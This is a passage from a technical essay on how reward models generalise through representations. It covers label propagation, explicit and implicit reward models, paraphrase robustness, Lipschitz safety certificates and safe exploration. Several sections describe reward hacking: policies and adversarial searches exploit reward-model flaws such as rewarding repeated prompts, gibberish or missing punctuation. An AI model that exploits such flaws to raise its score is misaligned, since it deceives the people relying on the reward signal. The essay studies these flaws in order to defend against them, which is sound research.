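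Checking only the items with uncertain labels would miss some errors. The harmful response with a score of 1/11, for example, would look like a fairly confident approval. Galatolo and Beloucif found that keeping only the pairs on which their probe was most confident barely improved the labels, and they could see no consistent pattern in its most confident errors. People should therefore also check items that have any rejected response among their close neighbours, however small its weight, and items on which a probe and neighbour averaging give different labels. The faulty backup script is in the second group, because the probe rejects it but its neighbours are approved. People should also check a random sample of the confident labels, to catch errors that both methods make.

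Anyone who spreads labels should also test the method on near-duplicate pairs, because average accuracy can be high even when the method fails on every such pair. For example, if 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful near-duplicates of good ones, a method that approves all 100 but labels everything else correctly is still 99% accurate.

Researchers can build such a test by taking approved responses, changing one decisive detail in each, such as a dose, a "not" or a comparison sign, and having people confirm that the changed version is bad. For neighbour averaging, they should leave the good version labelled and hide the bad version's label, because the method will be used in this situation. They should then reverse the test by labelling the bad version and checking whether nearby correct paraphrases lose their approval. For a probe, they should keep both versions, and preferably the whole topic,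 out of the training data to find out whether the learned direction applies to errors absent from that data.

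## How far do reward models generalise through representations?

A reward model also extends human judgements to responses that nobody has read. Label propagation does this by copying judgements between neighbours, whereas training a reward model adjusts the weights that turn each response's vector into a score. A single human comparison therefore changes the scores of all responses, by amounts that depend on their representations.

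### What one comparison does to every other score

In their study of reward models built on language models, Razin and colleagues derive what happens when training changes only the reward head u, whose inner product with a response's vector h gives the reward, and leaves the layers beneath it fixed. Suppose people prefer a response with vector h⁺ to one with vector h⁻. The loss for this comparison is

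−ln σ(⟨u, h⁺⟩ − ⟨u, h⁻⟩).

The derivative of −ln σ(z) is −σ(−z), so one step of gradient descent adds η · g · (h⁺ − h⁻) to u. Here η is the step size, and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong preference. The score of an unseen response with vector h then changes by

Δr = η · g · ⟨h, h⁺ − h⁻⟩.

The unseen response's score rises if its representation h has a larger inner product with the representation of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. Its wording matters only through its effect on h.

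Imagine a space with one coordinate for length and one for accuracy. In pair A, people prefer a long accurate answer (3, 1) to a short inaccurate one (1, 0), so the difference is (2, 1). In pair B, they prefer the same answer to one that is equally long but inaccurate (3, 0), so the difference is (0, 1). If u starts at zero, g is 0.5. With η = 0.1, one step on either pair has these effects:

| Unseen response | Vector | Change after pair A | Change after pair B |
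| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, accurate | (3, 1) | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Long, inaccurate | (3, 0) | +0.30 | 0 |
| Short, accurate | (1, 1) | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Short, inaccurate | (1, 0) | +0.10 | 0 |

After training on pair A, the long inaccurate answer scores twice as high as the short accurate one, though nobody said they liked length. Pair B rewards accuracy alone. Comparisons like pair A may be one reason many reward models preferred long wrong answers on RM-Bench.

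This formula implies that score changes are smooth in representation space. If two unseen responses are a distance d apart, their score changes differ by at most η · g · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ · d. Suppose the two paracetamol answers are 0.1 apart and the training pair is 1 apart. With the same η and g, the answers' score changes differ by at most 0.005, so training on a comparison about another subject changes both scores by almost the same amount. This is useful when both answers paraphrase the correct dose, but not when one gives the correct dose and the other a fatal one.

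Training on the dose pair itself helps only slowly. Each step widens the gap between the two scores by η · g · d². At first this is 0.0005 for the dose pair, a hundred times less than the 0.05 for a pair at distance 1. The training may also help with other errors, since each step lowers the scores of any that lie in the same direction.

In practice, developers usually train the layers beneath the head too, which can move close responses apart. Training these layers also adds terms to the formula that depend on the network's architecture. Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments, and the results still matched the predictions of the simpler analysis.

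### Explicit and implicit reward models

A reward model with a separate head is called explicit. An implicit reward model is an ordinary language model whose own probabilities define the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π is the probability the model now gives response y after prompt x, π_ref is the probability it gave before training, and β is a fixed coefficient. Doubling a response's probability raises its reward by 0.69β. DPO trains this kind of reward.

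The two kinds can share the same network, data and loss, but they generalise differently. In an implicit model, the effect of a comparison on an unseen response depends on the exact tokens. Razin and colleagues show that each inner product between two context vectors is multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. When the tokens at the two positions differ, the coefficient can be negative, so similarity between representations can change the reward in the wrong direction.

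Consider a model that answers a question in one word, with training that prefers "Yes" to "No". The step raises the raw score of "Yes" by one unit and lowers that of "No" by one unit. Because probabilities must add up to 1, every word's log-probability also falls by the average change in raw score, which is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4:

| Answer | Probability before | Role in training | Change in log-probability |
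| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 50% | preferred | +0.6 |
| No | 10% | rejected | −1.4 |
| Sure | 30% | unseen | −0.4 |
| Nope | 10% | unseen | −0.4 |

The reward for "Sure" falls, although it means the same as "Yes", and does not rise relative to the reward for "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, an implicit model never ranks unseen tokens better than chance, whereas an explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organised. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the widest-margin linear separator of the training data ranks correctly.

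A controlled experiment with longer responses gave a starker result. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree. They then trained four small language models to prefer agreement, each as both an explicit and an implicit reward model. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit ones scored 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new prompts. Guessing would score 0.5, so the implicit models nearly always ranked the disagreeing paraphrases higher.

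The explicit models clearly used the representations to extend a verdict to new wording. But agreement and disagreement are easy to tell apart, and the test did not include responses that differ in one decisive detail. The results on ordinary preference data, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, are less clear-cut:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
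| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the meaning was familiar and the wording was new. When models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit ones scored ten points higher, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Neither kind generalised from mathematics to chat and code. Reward models therefore seem to generalise through representations fairly well across wordings, but not reliably across subjects.

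Implicit models can recognise good responses without being able to write them, which counts against the explanation that they are weaker because they have to learn to do both. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which a correct answer is a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. On new graphs, implicit models could not produce a single correct route, but they picked the correct route over an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than explicit models (98.0%).

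### Rewording the benchmark

Explicit reward models also lost almost nine points on paraphrased and translated chat. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) examined this weakness in ten leading reward models. They applied 28 transformations to the response pairs in RewardBench, all meant to preserve which response was better. Some followed fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitated natural variation, such as paraphrases, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back. The rest each targeted one domain, for instance by renaming the variables in a program.

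Accuracy fell substantially for reward models of every type and size, often to below chance. One transformation exploited a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the correct solution always has its answer in a box and the incorrect one always has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one that scored highest on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations, so the original ranking is a poor guide to which model is most robust.

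These failures show that the scores are not smooth with respect to meaning, but the scores could still be smooth in representation space. Wu and colleagues did not measure how far each transformation moved a response's vector. A paraphrase can move it a long way, as Frias found for embedding models, and a smooth function may then give a very different score.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. For a response y with human score s and a paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

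(r(y) − s)² + α · (r(y) − r(ỹ))².

They set α to 10. If the model scores y correctly at 0.8 but scores its paraphrase 0.5, the first term is zero and the second is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way on the same human data:

| Category | Standard: original → transformed | Drop (points) | Paraphrase-trained: original → transformed | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
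| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% → 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% → 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% → 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% → 69.1% | 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, where the difference between the responses is subtle, the drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the transformed ones roughly halved. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points on the original pairs and rose by 3.6 points on the transformed ones, so more than half of the improvement came from doing worse on the originals. On Safety, the paraphrase-trained model did worse on both the original and the transformed pairs. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the original benchmark partly reflects overfitting, so losing some of it may matter less than it seems. They attribute the Safety result to a lack of safety examples in the training data.

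The benefit extended to transformations the model had not been trained on. On Chat Hard, the average drop they caused shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. This may be because a paraphrase can erase or alter a subtle difference between responses, in which case the original label no longer applies. In a practical test, Wu and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt and used each reward model to select one. A language model acting as judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's selection in up to 59% of cases.

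### The danger of too much smoothing

A reward model that gives every response the same score passes any consistency test but is useless. Training on paraphrases carries a milder form of this risk. If the paraphrasing program occasionally drops a "not" or changes a dose, the reward model learns to ignore the details that separate a good answer from a dangerous one.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, raise this concern about paraphrases and train for both properties at once. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites the answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model has to score the better version higher. For other pairs, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie, since neither answers it. If Δ is the difference between the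 two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ · [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ = 0. The first kind of pair resembles pair B in the earlier example, because it changes one relevant quality and tries to keep the rest fixed. The second kind discourages the model from rewarding length or style in themselves.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, the method reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for a strong earlier method that trains on responses taken from other prompts. It also did better on 21 of 23 reworded versions of the benchmark. But on Chat Hard, it beat the earlier method in only three of six comparisons. The gains were largest on Safety and Reasoning, so these results provide little evidence that the method solves the problem of subtle differences. The method also relies on a language model, rather than people, to judge the rewritten answers.

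### What smoothness promises in theory

If the true reward is smooth in the representation, a reward model should need fewer comparisons to learn it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive a rate. They assume that a fixed embedding with d coordinates determines the true reward, and that the probability of preferring one response to another varies smoothly with their embeddings. For a suitable neural network trained on n comparisons, the bound on the error in predicted preferences then shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, like

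n^(−k/(k + d)), where k = (1 + a) · s.

The number s measures smoothness, like the exponent in the Hölder condition, but it can exceed 1 for functions whose slopes also change smoothly. The constant a describes a further regularity condition.

Halving the bound requires 2^(1 + d/k) times as many comparisons. With k = 2, the cost grows very quickly with dimension:

| Dimensions | Comparisons needed to halve the bound |
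| --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 times as many |
| 10 | 64 times as many |
| 20 | about 2,000 times as many |
| 100 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many |

For a vector with 4,096 coordinates, increasing the number of comparisons from one to a million reduces this factor by less than 1%. The number of checked points needed to cover a space grows with dimension in a similar way. Greater smoothness would help a lot: with k = 20 and d = 20, four times as many comparisons are enough.

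Real reward models need far less data than the bound for thousands of dimensions suggests. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe did well on one dataset after training on only 500 pairs. The differences that matter for common preferences may involve only a few directions, or the reward may be much simpler than the theorem requires. In either case, the general guarantee does not explain why reward models succeed.

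The guarantee is also weakest for pairs with a clear winner. Sun and colleagues convert an error in a preference probability p into an error in the difference between two rewards by dividing by a term close to p(1 − p). An error of 0.001 in the probability becomes an error of 0.004 in the reward difference when p is 0.5, but about 0.1 when p is 0.99. They conclude that people should compare responses that are fairly close in reward. Nearly everyone would prefer the correct paracetamol dose to the fatal one, so the reward difference for that pair would be hard to estimate precisely even if the model predicted the preference well. The result for rewards also covers only "a large subset of the embedding space", so there may be exceptions.

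### Making new pairs from nearby points

Smoothness also makes it possible to enlarge a small set of human comparisons without writing new text. If nearby responses deserve similar scores, one can shift the vectors of a labelled pair slightly and keep the label. Tao, Du and Li (2025) do this in *Limited Preference Data?* with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses vectors and reconstructs them. They compress the vectors of the preferred and rejected responses to 16 numbers each, add random noise, and decode the results into a new pair of vectors with the same label.

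Their theorem states when the label remains correct. Let m be the gap in reward between the two original responses, σ the size of the noise, D the number of compressed coordinates and ε the reconstruction error. With high probability, the gap for the new pair is at least

m − C₁ · σ · √D − C₂ · ε

for some constants C₁ and C₂. Suppose both constants are 1, σ = 0.1, D = 16 and ε = 0.1. A pair with an original gap of 1 keeps a gap of at least 0.5. For a pair with a gap of 0.3, the bound is −0.2, so the order may reverse.

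The rewards in this theorem come from the best possible small network that takes the embedding as input, not from people, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that people would agree with the new label.

Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled pairs and added synthetic pairs to expand the set up to eightfold. They used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses, then scored the choices with a stronger reward model. On HH-RLHF, the score rose from 1.43 without synthetic pairs to 2.20, compared with 1.93 for the best method that generated new text. On a summarisation dataset, it rose from 0.78 to 1.48, compared with 1.23 for generating text. Generating the pairs took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for generating text.

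The results depended heavily on how the new vectors were made. Adding noise directly to the original vectors brought almost no gain, and sampling from a normal distribution fitted to them reduced the score on HH-RLHF to 0.94. The autoencoder probably works better because it keeps the new vectors close to those of real responses. The amount of noise also mattered, because too little adds almost nothing new and too much produces vectors that no longer match their labels. With fourfold expansion, the score was about 1.95 at a noise variance of 0.01, but 1.63 at 0.001 and 1.51 at 1.0.

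This is fairly good evidence that reward is smooth enough, along some directions, for the average response to benefit. But a reward model did the scoring, and it may miss the same errors as the models it scored. The method also can't supply the decisive contrast between near-duplicate answers if the original data lack it. As with label propagation, the 14-gram answer could get the 4-gram answer's label.

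### Why optimisation makes rare errors matter

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be dangerous to optimise. Developers use its scores to choose among responses or to train a model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. Both uses favour responses that the reward model scores too high.

Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but the reward model scores it above every good one. If a system generates N responses and picks the highest-scoring, it picks a bad one with probability 1 − 0.999^N. This is 0.1% for a single response, 1.6% for 16 responses and 40% for 512. The reward model is the same in all three cases, but a larger sample is more likely to include a bad response that it overrates.

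Reinforcement learning can amplify errors much more. Developers usually maximise the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose a bad response starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000, so a test on random responses would almost never find it. If the reward model scores it 1 point above all the others and β = 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to about 18%.

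A linear head's score also keeps growing in directions where it has no training data. After pair A in the earlier example, u is (0.10, 0.05). An inaccurate answer ten times as long as any in the training data, at (30, 0), would score 3.0, compared with 0.35 for the long accurate answer. This difference in scores doesn't violate any Lipschitz condition, because the two vectors are 27 apart. Such errors occur far from the data, whereas the fatal paracetamol answer may be very close to an approved one.

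### Searching for the errors first

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for these errors before a policy can exploit them. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy to find responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. For a target model r₁ and a second model r₂, the attacker's reward is

r₁ − λ · r₂, as long as r₁ is above the average score of ordinary responses to that prompt.

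If r₁ is below this threshold, the attacker receives a large penalty. Strong disagreement between the two models suggests that the response is unlike their training data. Giving r₂ more weight than r₁ steers the search towards responses that are bad, not merely unusual.

An attack succeeds if the target scores the attacking response above an ordinary one but the judge prefers the ordinary one. The researchers had four people judge 50 examples per method, and also used large language models as judges:

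| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Synonym swaps, human judges | Example of a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 20% | rewards repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% | rewards gibberish inside a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 82% | 18% | rewards missing punctuation |

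An older kind of attack swaps words for synonyms. It stays close to the original response and exposed far fewer errors. The second row also gives a reason to be cautious about automated evaluation, because the language model missed most of the attacks that people recognised.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 attacking responses to the training data, pairing each, as the rejected response, with an ordinary preferred one. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. In a synthetic test, the policies' peak quality improved only slightly, so the main gain was stability. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

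The method misses any error that both reward models make. If both score the 14-gram answer almost as highly as the 4-gram one, they don't disagree, so the attacker has no incentive to produce it.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

A cheaper defence is to distrust high scores for responses that look unfamiliar. Pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning, means ranking options by a cautious estimate of their value instead of the best guess. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it in the reward model's own representation space. They take the hidden state T at one layer of the reward model and train a small network P to predict it on typical responses. Predictions tend to be poor for responses unlike those in training, so the squared error serves as a penalty:

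cautious score = r − λ · ‖P − T‖².

With λ = 0.5, a response with reward 2 and a squared error of 3 scores 0.5. A more familiar response, with reward 1.5 and a squared error of 0.2, scores 1.4 and ranks higher despite its lower reward.

The researchers generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected one by each method. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512:

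| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the only benchmark whose questions Yu and colleagues used to train the predictor. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. When the questions became harder, choosing answers by the reward model's scores was worse than choosing without any guide.

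The penalty depends on a meaningful representation. When Yu and colleagues predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at 512 answers on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the features. A predictor that was too accurate also helped less, apparently because it could reconstruct unfamiliar responses too. Some of the benefit may come from format rather than reasoning. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because the answer didn't follow the required format.

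Bukharin and colleagues' results suggest a limit to pessimism. In a synthetic test that used a stronger reward model to judge quality, their disagreement score had a correlation with quality of −0.70 for adversarial responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. Unfamiliarity therefore helps identify bad responses at the extremes but is almost no guide to quality among normal ones. The 14-gram answer looks like a normal response, so a penalty for unfamiliarity would probably be about the same for both doses.

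Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy in training drifts away from the data its reward model learned from. Their method predicts the average reward for each prompt, labels the policy's responses good or bad if they score clearly above or below that prediction, and trains the reward model further on these labels. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose modestly, from 76.0% to 77.3%. The method adds no human judgements, so if the reward model already scores the 14-gram answer well above the average for its prompt, this training will tend to raise the score further.

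## Can checks at some points vouch for the behaviour between them?

A reward model's score for an unread response is an estimate, and it can be wrong. A safety argument needs a limit on how bad the unread responses could be, and smoothness can supply one. The argument has three premises:

1. The human evaluation v is Lipschitz in a stated representation space, and the developers know a constant L that works.
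2. People have checked some responses and scored each of them at least m above the threshold h for acceptable behaviour.
3. Every response that the model will ever give lies within a distance of m/L of a checked one.

Every response is then acceptable. If x lies within m/L of a checked response c,

v(x) ≥ v(c) − L · dist(x, c) ≥ (h + m) − L · (m/L) = h.

For example, if the correct paracetamol answer scores 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and L is 2, this radius is 0.2. The reasoning is valid, so any error must come from the premises. If the developers use L = 2 but the true constant is 20, the check covers a distance of only 0.02, and an answer 0.05 away that recommends a fatal dose would pass as safe.

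### The number of checks

Imagine that the representations fill a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, and that the distance between two of them is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The points within m/L of a checked response then form a smaller cube with sides of 2m/L. Filling the large cube takes

(L / 2m)^d

checks, if L/2m is a whole number. No other arrangement needs fewer, because the volumes of the small cubes have to add up to at least 1. Mathematicians call this smallest number the covering number. With a margin of 0.1, it grows as follows:

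| Dimensions | Checks if L = 1 | Checks if L = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 10²⁷ |
| 20 | 10¹⁴ | 10⁵⁴ |

Near-duplicate answers of 200 tokens had a ratio of at least 100 when their token vectors were averaged before the first layer, so a constant of L = 100 is not extreme. A larger margin reduces the number of checks needed, but with a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin cannot exceed 0.5. Even with a margin of 0.5, L = 100 requires 100^d checks, or 10²⁰ in ten dimensions.

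The argument also works under the weaker Hölder condition, with a radius of (m/C)^(1/α) in place of m/L. With C = 1, α = 1/2 and m = 0.1, the radius is 0.01 and the number of checks rises from 5^d to 50^d.

### Does behaviour fill the space?

Many language models use vectors with 4,096 coordinates, and 5^4096 is about 10²⁸⁶³. However, actual behaviour may occupy only a thin part of this space. Each point on a piece of string in a room has a position in three dimensions, but one number, the distance along the string, is enough to locate it. Researchers call this minimum number of coordinates the intrinsic dimension.

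A common way to estimate the data's dimension uses each point's two nearest neighbours. In many dimensions, volume grows so fast with distance that the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. If μ is the second distance divided by the first, the estimate is one divided by the average of ln μ. An average of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and an average of 0.05 gives 20.

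Estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models are low. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, examined the last token of multiple-choice prompts in 28 models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates and mostly found between 5 and 37 dimensions. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ran six smaller models on Wikipedia text and found peaks of 19 to 22 dimensions, or 1% to 3% of the coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports estimates orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates, which was above 3,500 in every model.

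If we take these numbers at face value and treat behaviour as filling a cube of that many dimensions, far fewer checks are needed, but often still too many. With L = 1 and m = 0.1, five dimensions need 3,125 checks, which people could easily do. Twenty dimensions need about 95 trillion, which would take a million people about 260 years if each judged a thousand responses a day.

The number of checks is also very sensitive to errors in the estimated dimension. For Pythia-1B, Mabrok's two estimators gave peak dimensions of about 22 and 30. That eight-dimension difference multiplies the number of checks by 5⁸, or about 390,000. According to *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026), the measures of dimension in use quantify different properties and need not agree.

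Even a single estimator of dimension can give different answers about the same model. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) gave models 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns. With few nouns, a passage's nearest neighbours mostly ended in the same noun, so the estimate described how one word's vector varies with its context. With many, the neighbours included other nouns, and the estimate described the whole set. The switch begins when the number of passages per noun falls to the number of neighbours the estimator uses, which for 128 neighbours means about 78 nouns. In one comparison, nouns seemed to have more dimensions than prepositions, but the order reversed when the comparison used equal numbers of distinct nouns and prepositions.

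The relevant scale for a certificate is the radius m/L, so an estimate from neighbours much farther apart than this may be a poor guide to how many checks are needed. Encyclopaedia text also contains few pairs like the two paracetamol answers, so a sample of it may miss the directions in which a small change matters.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer is a Lipschitz function of the one before, as in most networks. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every network researchers have examined, so they cannot be tracking the true dimension. The estimators also underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates instead reflect how evenly the variance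 is spread across directions.

They also point out that the true dimension of a language model's representations is zero, because the model can receive only a countable number of texts and a countable set of points has dimension zero. This doesn't make the space any easier to cover with checks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens. If no two of their vectors were within m/L of each other, each text would need its own check.

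To test coverage without estimating a dimension, developers can draw new responses at random and count how many lie within m/L of a checked one. That share could be very small. The two closest prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found at Llama's middle layer were 0.129 apart, so with a margin m of 0.4, a check on one would cover the other only if L were at most about 3.1.

### How engineers use the argument

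Engineers who tune robots or medical devices rely on this argument because a single bad trial can break a machine or hurt a patient. Their field is called safe exploration, or safe Bayesian optimisation when the aim is to find the best setting in few trials. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) surveys the field's algorithms and finds that most use either Lipschitz continuity or a classifier to judge whether an untried setting is safe.

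The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, dates from 2015. It starts from a set of settings that engineers already know to be safe. After each trial it computes a cautious lower estimate ℓ(x) of the safety score at each setting x, and then adds every setting x′ for which some x in the safe set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · dist(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the setting is a single number, the safety threshold h is 0.5, and the score can change by at most L = 2 per unit of the setting. The engineers know that 0 is safe, with a lower estimate of 0.9, so everything up to 0.2 is safe too. A trial at 0.2 gives a lower estimate of 0.8, which extends the safe range to 0.35. A trial at 0.35 gives 0.6, which extends the range only to 0.4. The steps shrink as the lower estimate approaches the threshold. If settings between 0.45 and 0.6 are unsafe, the algorithm may never reach safe settings above 0.6.

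Among the settings that could enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best, SafeOpt next tries the one with the most uncertain outcome. If its assumptions hold, it avoids every unsafe setting with probability at least 1 − δ, where the engineers choose δ in advance.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to agents that move through an environment, such as a rover. The agent may enter a new state only if it can get there through safe states and also get back. A software agent that deletes the only backup fails the second requirement. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent starts somewhere safe, and impossible without prior knowledge of the safety function, because the function might, for example, be discontinuous.

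This prior knowledge is the weak point in practice. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines how SafeOpt computes its lower estimate. SafeOpt uses Gaussian-process regression to get a prediction and a standard deviation σ for every setting, then subtracts β · σ from the prediction. The theory gives a formula for β, but it requires an upper limit on a measure of how irregular the unknown function is (its norm in a space of functions that the model defines). Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive such a limit from realistic knowledge, and every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as β = 2.

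They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions whose norm was exactly 10, with 10,000 runs per function. Where they used the formula, they set the permitted failure rate δ to 1%:

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% |
| Formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% |
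| Formula, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Formula, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Lipschitz rule alone | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

When the assumed limit was too low, the guarantee failed. When it was too high, most runs could not explore at all.

The last row is the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It leaves the Gaussian process to choose which trials look promising, but takes it out of the safety rule. If a trial at x gives a measurement y, and the noise is never larger than E, the new rule accepts x′ when

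y − E − L · dist(x, x′) ≥ h.

This is the certificate from the start of this section with an allowance for noise. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. Both were correct in the experiments, but the researchers computed L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, which is possible only when the function is known. The zeros in the last row therefore confirm the logic of the method but do not show that engineers can find L.

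Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers at least understand L, because it limits how fast the outcome can change as someone adjusts a setting. They also warn against estimating it from trials, since those trials would already have to be safe.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which is much faster to compute. They still assume a safe starting set and a known L, and guarantee safety with probability at least 1 − δ. Their margin of error includes a term L · λ, where λ is the distance within which measurements count as nearby, and more data cannot shrink this term. With L = 100 and λ = 0.1, the term would be 10, making the margin useless on a scale from 0 to 1. In their grid experiment, L was 0.08.

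Unlike these engineers, researchers who apply the method to a language model can test dangerous cases safely, because a person can read a dangerous answer in a laboratory without anyone acting on it. They can look for the steepest changes in evaluation by writing near-duplicate texts and having people judge them. But the largest ratio they find is only a lower bound on L, and the certificate needs an upper bound. An engineer may get an upper bound from the physics of a machine, but no comparable limit is known for how fast people's verdicts can change between texts.

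A more modest certificate might use local constants, as Murali and colleagues suggest for future work in their own setting. A small L for answers about gardening would certify only those answers, and someone would have to show that no answer in the region concerns pesticide doses.

### Is "between" the right word?

People often say that a model is reliable when it interpolates, meaning that a new case lies between known ones, and unreliable when it extrapolates. In one dimension the distinction is clear. In many dimensions, the usual definition is that a new point interpolates if it lies inside the convex hull of the known points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. (Three points on a page have a triangle as their hull.)

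By this definition, interpolation hardly ever happens in high dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier ones if N is below

2^(d/2) / d,

and almost certainly inside if N is above it. For d = 100 this is about 10¹³ points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the reason, which is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. In a ball of radius 1, the outermost layer of thickness 0.05 contains about 10% of the area in two dimensions, but more than 99% of the volume in a hundred.

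Balestriero and colleagues found the same thing in learned representations. They randomly selected some of the 512 features that a trained image network computes. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did.

A low intrinsic dimension does not change this. A string that winds through a room is one-dimensional, but its convex hull is three-dimensional. The dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, which Balestriero and colleagues confirmed with a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions.

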